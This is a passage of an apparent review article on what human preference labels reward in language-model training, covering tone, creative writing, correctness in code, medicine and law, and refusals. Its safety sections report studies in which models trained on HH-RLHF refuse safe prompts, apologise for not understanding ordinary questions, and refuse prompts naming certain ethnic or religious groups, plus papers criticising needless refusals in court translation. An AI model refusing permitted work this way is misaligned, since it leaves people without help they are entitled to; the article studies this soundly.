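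The way people produced these datasets may explain much of the contrast. Reddit jokes come from people who thought them worth posting, and voters are often there to be entertained. HH-RLHF's workers had asked a model for help, so a flippant reply usually failed to do the task. In PRISM, about three in five conversations concerned the participant's values or a controversy, where a joke could easily seem disrespectful. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown the same jokes to all four groups. Whatever the cause, Reddit votes are probably a poor guide to humor for a customer support model.

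A warm tone by itself makes little difference. In PRISM, one standard deviation more positive sentiment was associated with only 0.19 extra rating points, and praise for the user with 0.09. In Arena, a response with a positive tone beats an otherwise identical one about 51 percent of the time. A tentative tone has a slightly larger effect, lowering the win rate to between 47 and 48 percent.

These estimates may miss what people like about a chatbot's personality. The Manning chapter attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 to the model being more fun. If a chatbot is entertaining in nearly every response, Fradkin and colleagues' method assigns most of that appeal to the chatbot's own constant and very little to tone. Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM has the same limitation, and their sentiment measure uses fixed rules that can't detect wit.

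Arena's team noticed that newer chatbots showed more emotion. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, therefore added sentiment and the number of emoji to the earlier style controls. Arena warns that this analysis is observational and that positive responses may also be better ones. Removing the effect of sentiment from a ranking could then remove some of the effect of quality as well.

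### Creative writing

Readers' choices between stories are fairly predictable. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories from Reddit, 43,827 for training and 2,480 for testing, and selected the test pairs to reduce known biases. The best general-purpose model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the human preference on 73 percent of the test pairs. Reward models trained on the training pairs reached 78 percent.

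With 2,480 test pairs, a five-point gap is well beyond chance, which shows that the training labels contain information about readers' taste that a general-purpose judge lacks. But the untrained judge already beats guessing by 23 points, so most of what these reward models can predict doesn't depend on learning this audience's habits.

Fein and colleagues used an online study to test whether the reward models had learned only what does well on Reddit, where readers also reward jokes and slang. People judged new stories written by language models, and the reward models' preferences again agreed with theirs. This is good evidence that the reward models learned something broader than Reddit's customs, though the 22 percent of test pairs they got wrong could reflect either labeling errors or real differences in taste.

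Scores on such benchmarks also depend on how researchers run the test. *EnGRICH* (2026), a later paper on reward models, presents every LitBench pair in both orders and averages the results, so that a model can't raise its score by favoring whichever story comes first. It also tests models on 1,959 Arena pairs from a separate benchmark of writing quality.

WritingPreferenceBench, released in 2025, controls for length by pairing texts of similar length, and neither text has grammatical or factual errors. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes the benchmark's construction and uses 263 of its pairs, which cover poetry, scripts, humor and five other kinds of writing. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours and then scored texts from 0 to 3 on creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three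 evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

Agreement between two of three people is a weak requirement, because two will always agree unless someone considers the texts equal. The minimum score difference probably removes more pairs, likely those on which experienced readers disagree or have no clear preference. A reward model that does well on the remaining pairs has learned to recognize differences that professionals find fairly obvious, but it may still be poor at predicting which of two good poems a particular reader will like.

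LiteraryTaste, which Chung and colleagues released in 2025, is better suited to studying individual readers. According to Chen and colleagues, it contains 60 people's stated reading preferences and each person's choices from 100 pairs of creative texts. The stated preferences were of limited use for modeling the choices. Similarly, PRISM participants' general priorities did not help predict how much they rewarded length, but specific requests for shorter or longer answers did. A developer who wants to match a reader's taste may therefore learn more by asking about a particular story than by asking which qualities the reader values in fiction.

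These results don't show whether readers prefer longer stories. Pairs of equal length can't reveal such a preference, and neither Arena's style controls nor Fradkin and colleagues' analysis estimates a separate length coefficient for fiction. About 19 percent of the English Arena prompts that a language model sorted by topic are requests for writing, so there are enough votes to estimate that coefficient. Researchers would first have to separate stories from emails and essays, because readers may well prefer longer stories but shorter emails.

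## Facts, code, medicine and law: do the labels follow correctness?

When a request has no right answer, a preference for length or lists may be a matter of taste. For questions of fact, code, medicine and law, researchers can check whether the preferred response was also the more correct one. Random labeling errors would only reduce how often correct answers are preferred, while shortcuts such as judging by length would make correct answers lose in particular kinds of cases.

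### Accuracy in Chatbot Arena

Fradkin and colleagues provide the broadest estimate. They had a language model score the accuracy of both responses in every Arena vote they used. The table converts their estimates into the share of votes a perfectly accurate response would win against a less accurate but otherwise identical one.

| Accuracy score of the other response (0 to 10) | Win rate of the perfect response |
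|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

Voters mostly ignore small errors but punish large ones. They choose a response scored 7 over one scored 3 about 73 percent of the time. A response that scored 5 said China's college entrance exam takes place on the last weekend of June, then gave June 7 and 8 as the dates for two recent years. Another, which scored 0, claimed to have watched a YouTube video and made up a timestamp.

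Roughly tripling a response's length can make up for a minor error, and some voters may notice the error and decide that the extra material is worth it. But length can't make up for a serious error, since a perfect response would still win 71 percent of the time if the longer one scored only 3.

Accuracy matters less on prompts whose winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. When this tendency is one standard deviation stronger, a perfectly accurate response beats one scored 7 for accuracy 54 percent of the time instead of 57, and a 7 beats a 3 about 64 percent of the time instead of 73.

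Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16 percent of users give accuracy no weight at all, assuming that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, a model in which 10 percent of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data about equally well. A model with three groups of users predicts votes better than either. In that model, 35 percent of users give accuracy near-zero weight and 17 percent give it more than five times the average weight. Users clearly differ a lot in how much accuracy matters to them, but the share who ignore it is very uncertain.

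These results depend on GLM 5.2's accuracy scores, which it assigned without running any code. For creative requests, it scored internal consistency and instruction-following instead. If its errors are random, the results understate how sensitive voters are to accuracy. Before any correction, the response with the higher score wins 58 percent of the time. A second model ranked the two responses in the same order as GLM 5.2 in 84 percent of the votes where neither model scored them as tied. If the two models err independently and equally often, each is wrong in about 9 percent of these cases, and correcting for that raises the win rate only to about 60 percent. The correction would be larger if it included the many votes where only one model scored the responses as tied.

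Shared errors would have the opposite effect. If the model scores an invented detail as accurate and the voter also believes it, the vote counts as evidence that people reward accuracy. The two models' scores also disagreed more often when prompts or responses were very long, so less reliable scores may explain part of the drop on prompts that call for long answers.

### Confidence and hedging

In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the crowdworkers who missed more factual errors in assertive text also preferred the more assertive outputs overall. HH-RLHF shows a similar pattern. Movva and colleagues found that responses that express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly win about 43 percent of the time, a win-rate change of −14 points. The two responses differ in this way in 23 percent of pairs. Workers also favored direct advice over clarifying questions, by 7 points. On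 Reddit, giving a definitive answer without qualifications raises the win rate by 8 points.

People don't reward confidence in every dataset, though. PRISM participants, who often discussed controversial topics, penalized responses by 8 points for asserting definitive opinions instead of staying neutral. In Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's circumstances had no detectable effect.

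The result for HH-RLHF has two possible explanations. Workers may have rejected evasive responses to questions the model could have answered, which is what a developer would want, or they may have rejected honest uncertainty in favor of a confident guess. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels may learn to avoid any uncertainty instead of learning to help where it can. Counting the labels of each type would require checking whether the direct answers were right.

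Fradkin and colleagues come closer to separating tone from correctness because they compare responses with equal accuracy scores. Among these responses, a tentative tone lowers the win rate by only two or three points, and an assertive tone lowers it by about one. Assuming that tastes follow a normal distribution, they estimate that about 45 percent of users like an assertive tone and 37 percent like a tentative one.

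Arena voters don't seem to reward confidence much for its own sake. The greater danger is that confidence helps wrong answers more than right ones, as the crowdworkers' missed errors suggest. The Arena analysis can't test this because it assumes that tone has the same effect at every level of accuracy.

### Citations

Citations help readers check facts only if they open the sources. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzes votes between models that search the web. Citations that supported the claim beside them and citations that were irrelevant to it raised a response's chance of winning by nearly the same amount, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A citation counted as irrelevant if, for example, its source covered a loosely related topic or the claim went slightly beyond what the source said, and a voter who only glanced at the links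 would miss either problem.

Users of a similar platform for questions about scientific literature were more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) reports that they clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. Length also mattered less to them, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*. People who ask about research papers may know the literature or be more willing to look up a reference, but the comparison doesn't test either explanation.

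*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer but more diverse citations. They also penalized responses whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, which can happen when a model invents a source. A reader can spot that mismatch from the response alone. Length still had a large effect in one of the two datasets, changing the win rate by 21 points.

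### Code and data analysis

For code, the most direct test would be to run both programs and see whether people chose the one that works. HelpSteer3's code pairs would suit this test, as would votes from Copilot Arena, which shows developers competing completions in their own coding environment.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, data analysis. Users uploaded their own data and a question, and two AI agents each wrote and ran code and produced a report. The researchers collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. The agents could see error messages and fix their code, so the remaining mistakes were more likely to be flawed methods than code that failed to run.

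Among the votes for which users gave reasons, 61 percent cited completeness, 49 percent accuracy and 32 percent better charts. Sun and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the effects of nine measurable features together, accounting for which models were competing. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68, which would turn an even contest into a 63 percent win rate. Tables and longer running times had similar effects. Word count had no detectable effect once the regression included the other features.

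Three language models judged 500 of the pairs. In 37 pairs, they agreed that one report had better figures but the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of those 37 pairs (40.5 percent), while the three models chose it in 68 to 78 percent.

In one of the 500 pairs, about survival analysis, the user preferred the report with stronger charts. According to explanations generated by two of the models, the other report handled censoring properly, meaning it accounted for people whose outcome was still unknown when observation ended. It also didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Even a careful reader without statistical training would probably miss both points.

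This suggests a shortcut, but 15 out of 37 could also result from users choosing at random between better charts and better methods. The models' own scores can't serve as a benchmark, because the same models judged which report was more correct. Settling the question would require statisticians to check the analyses or researchers to plant known errors in them.

### Medicine

Experts should be better than crowdworkers at noticing errors in their own field. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians chose the better of two responses to a medical case or question without knowing which models had written them. They also scored responses from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for clinically significant failures.

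For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check a clinician's choice against the same clinician's scores. They report how often the preferred response scored lower than the other, and how often it scored no higher. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties.

| Quality | Preferred response scored higher | Same score | Preferred response scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
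| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, when a clinician gave two responses different scores for accuracy, the vote went to the more accurate one about 97 percent of the time. For harmlessness, the figure is 93 percent. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, and emphasize that in 39 to 46 percent of votes the preferred response had no advantage on a given quality. But nearly all of these votes are ties, in which the clinician gave both responses the same score for that quality.

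This agreement may be inflated because the same person made the choice and gave the scores. A clinician who likes a response overall may give it higher marks for everything, including accuracy. If a clinician misses an error, the error affects neither the score nor the choice. Independent experts would have to score the responses to show how often that happens.

The researchers also tested which features predict the votes. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than guessing, accuracy and harmlessness alone scored 0.55, and a group of "surface" features scored 0.59. Combined with signs of refusal, which added almost nothing, the two groups scored 0.73. They must overlap heavily, since their separate scores add up to far more than that. "Surface" is a questionable name for a group that includes clinicians' ratings of completeness, because leaving out a warning sign can endanger a patient.

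Preference looks like a worse guide to quality when models are compared with each other. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most preferred, yet 18 percent of its harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 7 percent for the runner-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Elhassan and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the failure rates they list for twelve models give a correlation close to zero. Neither correlation is very informative, because the models didn't answer the same cases. Some models had to interpret electrocardiograms, a task on which 87 percent of responses failed on accuracy.

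Length is a more plausible concern because preferred responses were longer on average, and clinicians marked about half of long responses as inaccurate, compared with a quarter of short ones. Difficult cases may produce both longer responses and more errors, so this doesn't prove that length misled anyone. A stronger test would change which response is longer and ask the same experts again.

### Law

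In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this test with practicing lawyers. They took 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as drafting a reply to a motion or checking a contract for change-of-control clauses. For each task, they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents to an excellent, good and intermediate standard of analysis, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgment and nuance.

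Fifty-one lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and chose the document intended to be better 66.9 percent of the time. But the document intended to be better was also longer in 99.3 percent of comparisons, so the lawyers could have been rewarding either quality or length.

To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to reverse the length gap. For example, a 1,000-word document paired with an excellent one of 2,000 words would grow to about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

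A simple calculation divides the original lead into a part that comes from length, L, and a part that comes from everything else, Q:

before the reversal: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after the reversal: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 points. Length accounts for about two-thirds of the lead, and the excellent document would win 57 percent of the time if both were equally long. The calculation assumes that reversing the lengths changes nothing else, which is doubtful because a model that has to write three times as much may add useful analysis along with padding.

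The size of the length gap mattered little. In the original comparisons, the better document won 64 percent of the time when the lengths were closest and 66 percent when they were furthest apart. This suggests that lawyers notice which document is longer and treat that as a sign of thoroughness. If they valued each additional page of analysis, the win rate should rise with the gap.

Detailed checklists didn't help. Lawyers who scored each document against criteria written by legal experts gave the better one the higher score only 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The checklists may have measured qualities other than those the instructions varied. They covered legal substance and subtracted points for invented material, but Yang and colleagues don't compare the lawyers' preferences with a separate measure of legal correctness. The experiment therefore shows that length can sway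 experts, but not that they choose legally wrong answers.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) defined correctness in advance instead of asking people which response they preferred. It used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four models answered each question from a set of legal passages, and in half of the cases the passage with the answer was missing. A language model then labeled the responses.

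If the passages contained the answer, responses were judged first on whether they attempted it, then on whether they stayed faithful to the passages, then on whether they reached the correct conclusion, and last on whether they included the essential qualifications. If the passages didn't contain the answer, declining to answer was always preferred to answering. HH-RLHF's workers, by contrast, tended to reject responses that made this kind of admission.

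Better-defined labels still contained a length artifact. Correct refusals are usually shorter than invented answers, and complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones. Ministral-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, identified the preferred response 59.3 percent of the time before training on the legal pairs and 61.9 percent after. When the researchers rewrote responses to be closer in length, the same training raised accuracy to 81.8 percent. Adding general pairs about using sources raised it to 84.9 percent.

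The trained model also improved on yes-or-no questions about American housing law. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time. Afterward, it was right on 61 percent of the questions whose answer was yes and 74 percent of those whose answer was no. On American bar exam questions, it gained only four points, which could be due to chance. Training on these labels seems to help a model check an answer against the text it is given, but to help much less with legal reasoning. A language model produced the labels, and practicing lawyers have not yet checked them.

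### Which errors annotators can catch

Annotators are most likely to catch errors that are easy to check for. Someone who posts a video can tell that a time stamp is invented, and any reader can see that an in-text citation is missing from the reference list. A developer who tries a completion in their own project quickly finds out if it crashes. In these cases, the label contains information about correctness even if the annotator has no special training.

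An error is much harder to catch if the annotator has to open a source or understand a statistical method. Expertise helps only if annotators apply it, and comparing two responses encourages them to work quickly. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, which leaves little time to verify a clause or a precedent. Those with at least 20 years of experience chose the better document only 56 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have overlooked differences in quality or been less impressed by length.

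Experts can also disagree about what is correct. The clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about how confident or fair a response was. For medical questions, a single clinician's label is therefore weak evidence that a response is right, and a crowdworker's label is probably weaker. Developers who need labels to follow correctness in such domains have to check the responses before anyone states a preference, by running the code, opening the sources or having several experts look for errors.

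## Harmful and contested requests: refusal, neutrality and opinion

When a user asks for insults, a sexual story or the model's opinion on abortion, people disagree about whether the model should comply at all. Researchers therefore can't check an annotator's choice the way they can check code by running it or a claim by opening its cited source.

The public datasets contain the same disagreement. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers a response's win rate by 14 points, to about 43 percent. In Chatbot Arena, refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points, to about 35 percent, the largest effect of any feature they found in that dataset.

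### Who judged, and what they compared

| Dataset | What the response does | Win-rate change | Pairs that differ in this way | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% | Paid crowdworkers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 points | 27% | People |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfills a request that violates content guidelines | +10 points | 15% | Mostly GPT-4o |
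| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% | Visitors to the website |

HH-RLHF's workers and Arena's visitors both judged responses to prompts they had written themselves, but they wrote them for different reasons. A worker who asked how to rob a bank was following instructions to provoke harmful responses and pick them out, not looking for advice. An Arena visitor who asks for an erotic story probably wants one. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) accordingly models Arena's users as people who know that some models may refuse, decide whether to make a risky request, and then choose the best response.

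Arena and HH-RLHF also differ in the responses they pair. Arena matches chatbots from companies with different content policies, so a visitor can see a refusal next to a full answer. HH-RLHF's responses all come from Anthropic's early models, which often handled a harmful request in similar ways. Only 9 percent of its pairs differ in whether a response engages with a violent or illegal request. Even if all of those pairs were in the harmless portion of the dataset, they would make up only about a third of it. For the rest of that portion, the workers must have chosen on some other basis.

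Ethical refusals seem to do even worse in Arena than Movva and colleagues' estimate suggests. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) found that they cut a response's win rate from 36 to 8 percent, according to *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026). Movva and colleagues' refusal feature probably includes milder reluctance, since it is active in 16 percent of Arena's pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8 percent.

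These votes don't prove that people dislike refusals as such, because the models that refuse most could also be worse in other ways. Kireyev avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes grants it. Kireyev matched near-identical risky prompts in logs of real conversations and checked whether the user sent another message after the first reply. Thirteen combinations of model and conversation log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users significantly less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

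This is good evidence that some refusals drive users away, but it doesn't show whether the model should have refused. Continuing isn't a sign of approval either. Kireyev attributes the positive estimate for GPT-3.5, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, to users who retried the refused request.

### What the harmless half of HH-RLHF contains

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) studied what HH-RLHF's labels reward when neither response is a clear refusal. They read a random tenth of the harmless half, about 4,200 conversations, and sorted them by how the model behaved in the chosen version.

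| Category | Share | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Misunderstands, repeats the question, asks for more information or writes nonsense |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about a minority group |

In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail. The chosen response asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick from instead. The rejected response proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The worker may have been right that the rejected response was worse, but training on this pair makes the model more likely to help frame someone. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", because "chosen" suggests a good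 response when the worker could only pick the less bad one.

These percentages depend on the researchers' own judgment, and only one of them read each conversation. When they labeled 400 conversations a second time, the totals for each category were similar, but the kappa was only 0.50. In one case, the model said it wished the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one reader called harmful and another acceptable. The unstable ratings in PluriHarms also suggest that harm is hard to judge consistently. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels and applied it to the whole harmless half, with similar results. This adds little support for the figure for acceptable conversations, the smallest category, because the classifier was right about them only 52 percent of the time.

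The three categories also fit mild prompts poorly. The workers' attempts to provoke harm range from questions about violent crime to one about what the model would write in alphabet soup. One worker asked whether time flows only forward. A sensible answer to that question isn't a refusal, a failure or a harmful response, so the 11.8 percent may understate how many chosen responses are fine. The 43.7 percent that the researchers found harmful is much harder to explain away.

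BeaverTails, a related dataset from Peking University, has the same problem as HH-RLHF. Its own annotators judged 45 percent of the preferred responses to be harmful. But they also labeled the safety of each response separately, so a developer can find and remove the harmful ones, whereas HH-RLHF's pairs record only which response was worse.

### What models learn from these labels

Chehbouni and colleagues then used DPO to train three older language models on HH-RLHF. They chose models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any refusals to the dataset. They trained each model on three versions of the data: the helpful half alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version without prompts that contain any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the resulting models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that can sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

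| Model | Training data | Refuses safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful half | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful half | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful half | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
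| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The models learned to refuse from the harmless half, and they refused unsafe prompts more often than safe ones. Their text was also less toxic in a separate test. But many of the refusals look more like confusion than caution. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia apologized and said it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1 percent after training on the helpful half. Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the table counts these apologies as refusals. Such apologies are to be expected, because the labels so often reward responses for failing to understand.

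The models also treated demographic groups differently. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92 percent of the safe prompts when they mentioned African Americans and 88 percent when they mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30 percent for "young" and 20 percent for "older". "Young" is relatively more common in the helpful half of HH-RLHF, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are relatively more common in the harmless half. The model seems to have learned to treat some groups' names as signs of a harmful request.

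This comparison is fairly convincing because the prompts differ only in the group mentioned. But the percentages don't apply to ordinary questions, because the safe prompts are about nonsensical forms of discrimination, which makes them unusually likely to trigger a refusal.

Removing prompts with identity terms, about 4 percent of the data, further tests this explanation. It made GPT-2 refuse fewer safe prompts for nearly every group. On XSTest, GPT-2 and OPT refused fewer safe prompts after filtering but also fewer unsafe ones, while Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models refusing less overall.

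Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the work behind HH-RLHF. By their classification, only 16 used the dataset, eight for work on safety and eight to test optimization methods. Half of the papers mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an inevitable result of making models safer. Some conflict is unavoidable, since no model can both explain how to kill someone and refuse to. But at least part of the trade-off comes from the quality of the data. A model that apologizes when asked about a contract, for example, has become less helpful without making anyone safer.

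### How many safety labels are wrong

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, tried to measure error rates in safety datasets without paying people to relabel them. They assumed that conversations with similar embeddings should have the same true label. If a conversation marked harmless is surrounded by similar ones marked harmful, its label is probably wrong. The method uses how often neighboring labels agree to estimate the probabilities that a truly harmless or harmful conversation receives each label. It then uses these probabilities to decide how many labels to flag, and flags the ones that conflict most with their neighbors.

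The researchers summarize a dataset's quality as

credibility = 1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K)

where I is the table for perfect labeling, K is the number of categories (two here) and ‖T − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Perfect labels score 1.

| Dataset | Flagged as errors | Credibility before correction | Credibility after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
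| HH-RLHF, harmless half | 15.1% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 0.88 | 0.93 |

HH-RLHF's score of 0.50 means that, by this estimate, a harmful conversation was about as likely as a harmless one to be labeled "harmless", so the labels contained no information about harm. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they prepared the data. They split each pair into two separate conversations and labeled the chosen one harmless and the rejected one harmful. For the detective's request, a response that helps to frame a homeless man is therefore labeled "harmless", even if the worker compared the two responses correctly.

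The 15.1 percent therefore doesn't mean that workers picked the wrong response in 15 percent of pairs. The Red-Team figure has a similar problem, because workers rated the harmfulness of whole conversations, and Zhu and colleagues gave each exchange the label of its conversation. An innocent exchange about needing help with a plan, in a harmful conversation, then counts as a labeling error. The 4.5 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF is closer to a true error rate, because its annotators labeled the safety of each response.

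Even that figure is uncertain, because the researchers checked their method against human judgment only on a different type of text, online comments labeled for toxicity. People confirmed 415 of 1,000 labels that the method had flagged as errors, and found errors in 189 of 1,000 labels that it hadn't flagged.

The method still shows that the two kinds of label aren't interchangeable. A classifier trained on the split HH-RLHF data was right 50 percent of the time on test data prepared in the same way, no better than chance. The same classifier reached 86 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF. HH-RLHF's comparisons are therefore a poor basis for a filter for harmful text.

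### Reversing the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues treated Arena's votes against refusals as a safety problem and tried reversing some of them. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models on which random guessing scores 25 percent.

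With the original votes, the reward model scored 8.9 percent on the safety questions, far below chance, which means it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Reversing 1,000 votes raised the score to 46.2 percent. Performance on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the margin of error. The two Arena releases contained about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small fraction of the labels had a large effect on the safety score.

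The same reversals change Arena's chatbot rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains 112 points and overtakes Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the usual scale, a 112-point lead corresponds to winning about 66 percent of the time. Of 30 chatbots, 16 move by at least 50 points. A chatbot's original ranking therefore depends partly on how readily it complies with requests that others refuse.

Movva and colleagues assume that the refusal was the better response in the pairs whose votes they reversed. They looked at pairs with a strong refusal feature and found correct refusals of toxic requests, often next to unsafe responses. But they chose which votes to reverse by the strength of the feature, without judging each pair. The benchmark can't fully test their assumption, because its safety score depends on its designers' view of which response is safe.

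The four pairs that Movva and colleagues print show how much the cases vary. In one, the chosen response hints at a woman's sexual attraction to her dog, and many developers would gladly reverse that vote. In another, the user wants a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One chatbot wrote it, and the other declined because the story implied harmful acts. Cannibalism is a familiar subject in fiction, so a reader could reasonably prefer the interview. Reversing this vote may teach a reward model to favor an unnecessary refusal, and a single safety score doesn't show how often that happened. Testing the corrected model on safe prompts that sound dangerous, like those Chehbouni and colleagues used, would help to find out.

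### Refusals that people are right to dislike

Some refusals should lose pairwise comparisons. Courts, for example, have to work with descriptions of crimes, and refusing to translate a witness statement doesn't help them. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that models refused 6.4 percent of translation tasks and 7.2 percent of summarization tasks for content or ethical reasons. *Blind Refusal* (2026) similarly criticizes models for refusing to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd.

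People may also object to how a model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 participants to evaluate 3,840 request-response pairs. Partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but no actionable details, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A vote against a refusal in Arena could therefore reflect a preference for a more tactful response that still withholds the dangerous part. If neither chatbot gave such a response, the label can't show whether the voter would have preferred it.

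*Let Them Down Easy!* also suggests that people's reactions are a poor guide to which requests a model should refuse. The way the model responded accounted for 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent accounted for only 0.04 percent. If participants had been judging whether each refusal was necessary, intent should have mattered much more.

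People can dislike refusals enough to prefer worse responses. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that users were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. An honest refusal is usually better than a made-up answer, but users who don't realize the answer is made up have no reason to prefer the refusal. Users were more satisfied with occasional refusals when an explanation was added, which again suggests that how a model refuses matters.

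Deciding whether to reverse a vote requires judging the request as well as checking whether the losing response was a refusal. An automatic search for refusals could flag both a request for a court translation and one for instructions on drugging a stranger, but the two should get different labels.

### Political and religious questions

Participants in PRISM often chose to discuss controversial topics. They disliked it when a model asserted firm opinions, and disliked it even more when a model declined to give any opinion.

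| What the response does in PRISM | Win-rate change | Pairs that differ in this way |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging the prompt | +44 points | 23% |
| Answers a prompt about abortion with substantive information | +11 points | 4% |
| Discusses religion neutrally and stays on topic | +9 points | 6% |
| Uses a neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions | +5 points | 10% |
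| Avoids personal opinions and uses a neutral, informational tone | −8 points | 24% |
| Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 points | 22% |
| Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| Lacks substantive information about Israel and Palestine | −18 points | 2% |

Movva and colleagues conclude that participants want the model to engage with the question in a balanced way. An answer about abortion could, for instance, explain what the law says and why people disagree, without recommending a position. The results on abortion, religion and Israel support the claim about engagement well, since participants consistently preferred answers with substance.

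The evidence that participants rewarded balance is weaker. Two features with almost the same description, a neutral tone without personal opinions, had opposite effects (+5 and −8 points). The negative one may mostly capture responses that avoid the question, but the description doesn't make that clear. Presenting both sides' arguments made no difference on average. Participants seem to have rewarded information in a measured tone, whether or not the response listed each side's arguments.

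These are also averages over people with very different views. The analysis doesn't record whether a model's opinion agreed with the participant's own, which could strongly affect their rating.

Arena's visitors penalized caution more than PRISM's participants did. Responses with disclaimers, hypotheticals or other noncommittal framing lost 21 points in Arena, while responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering lost only 10 in PRISM. The topics and chatbots also differ, so this doesn't prove that Arena's visitors have less patience with neutrality. But a developer who wants a model to stay neutral on abortion should be wary of training it on Arena's votes.

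### Values that have little to do with the question

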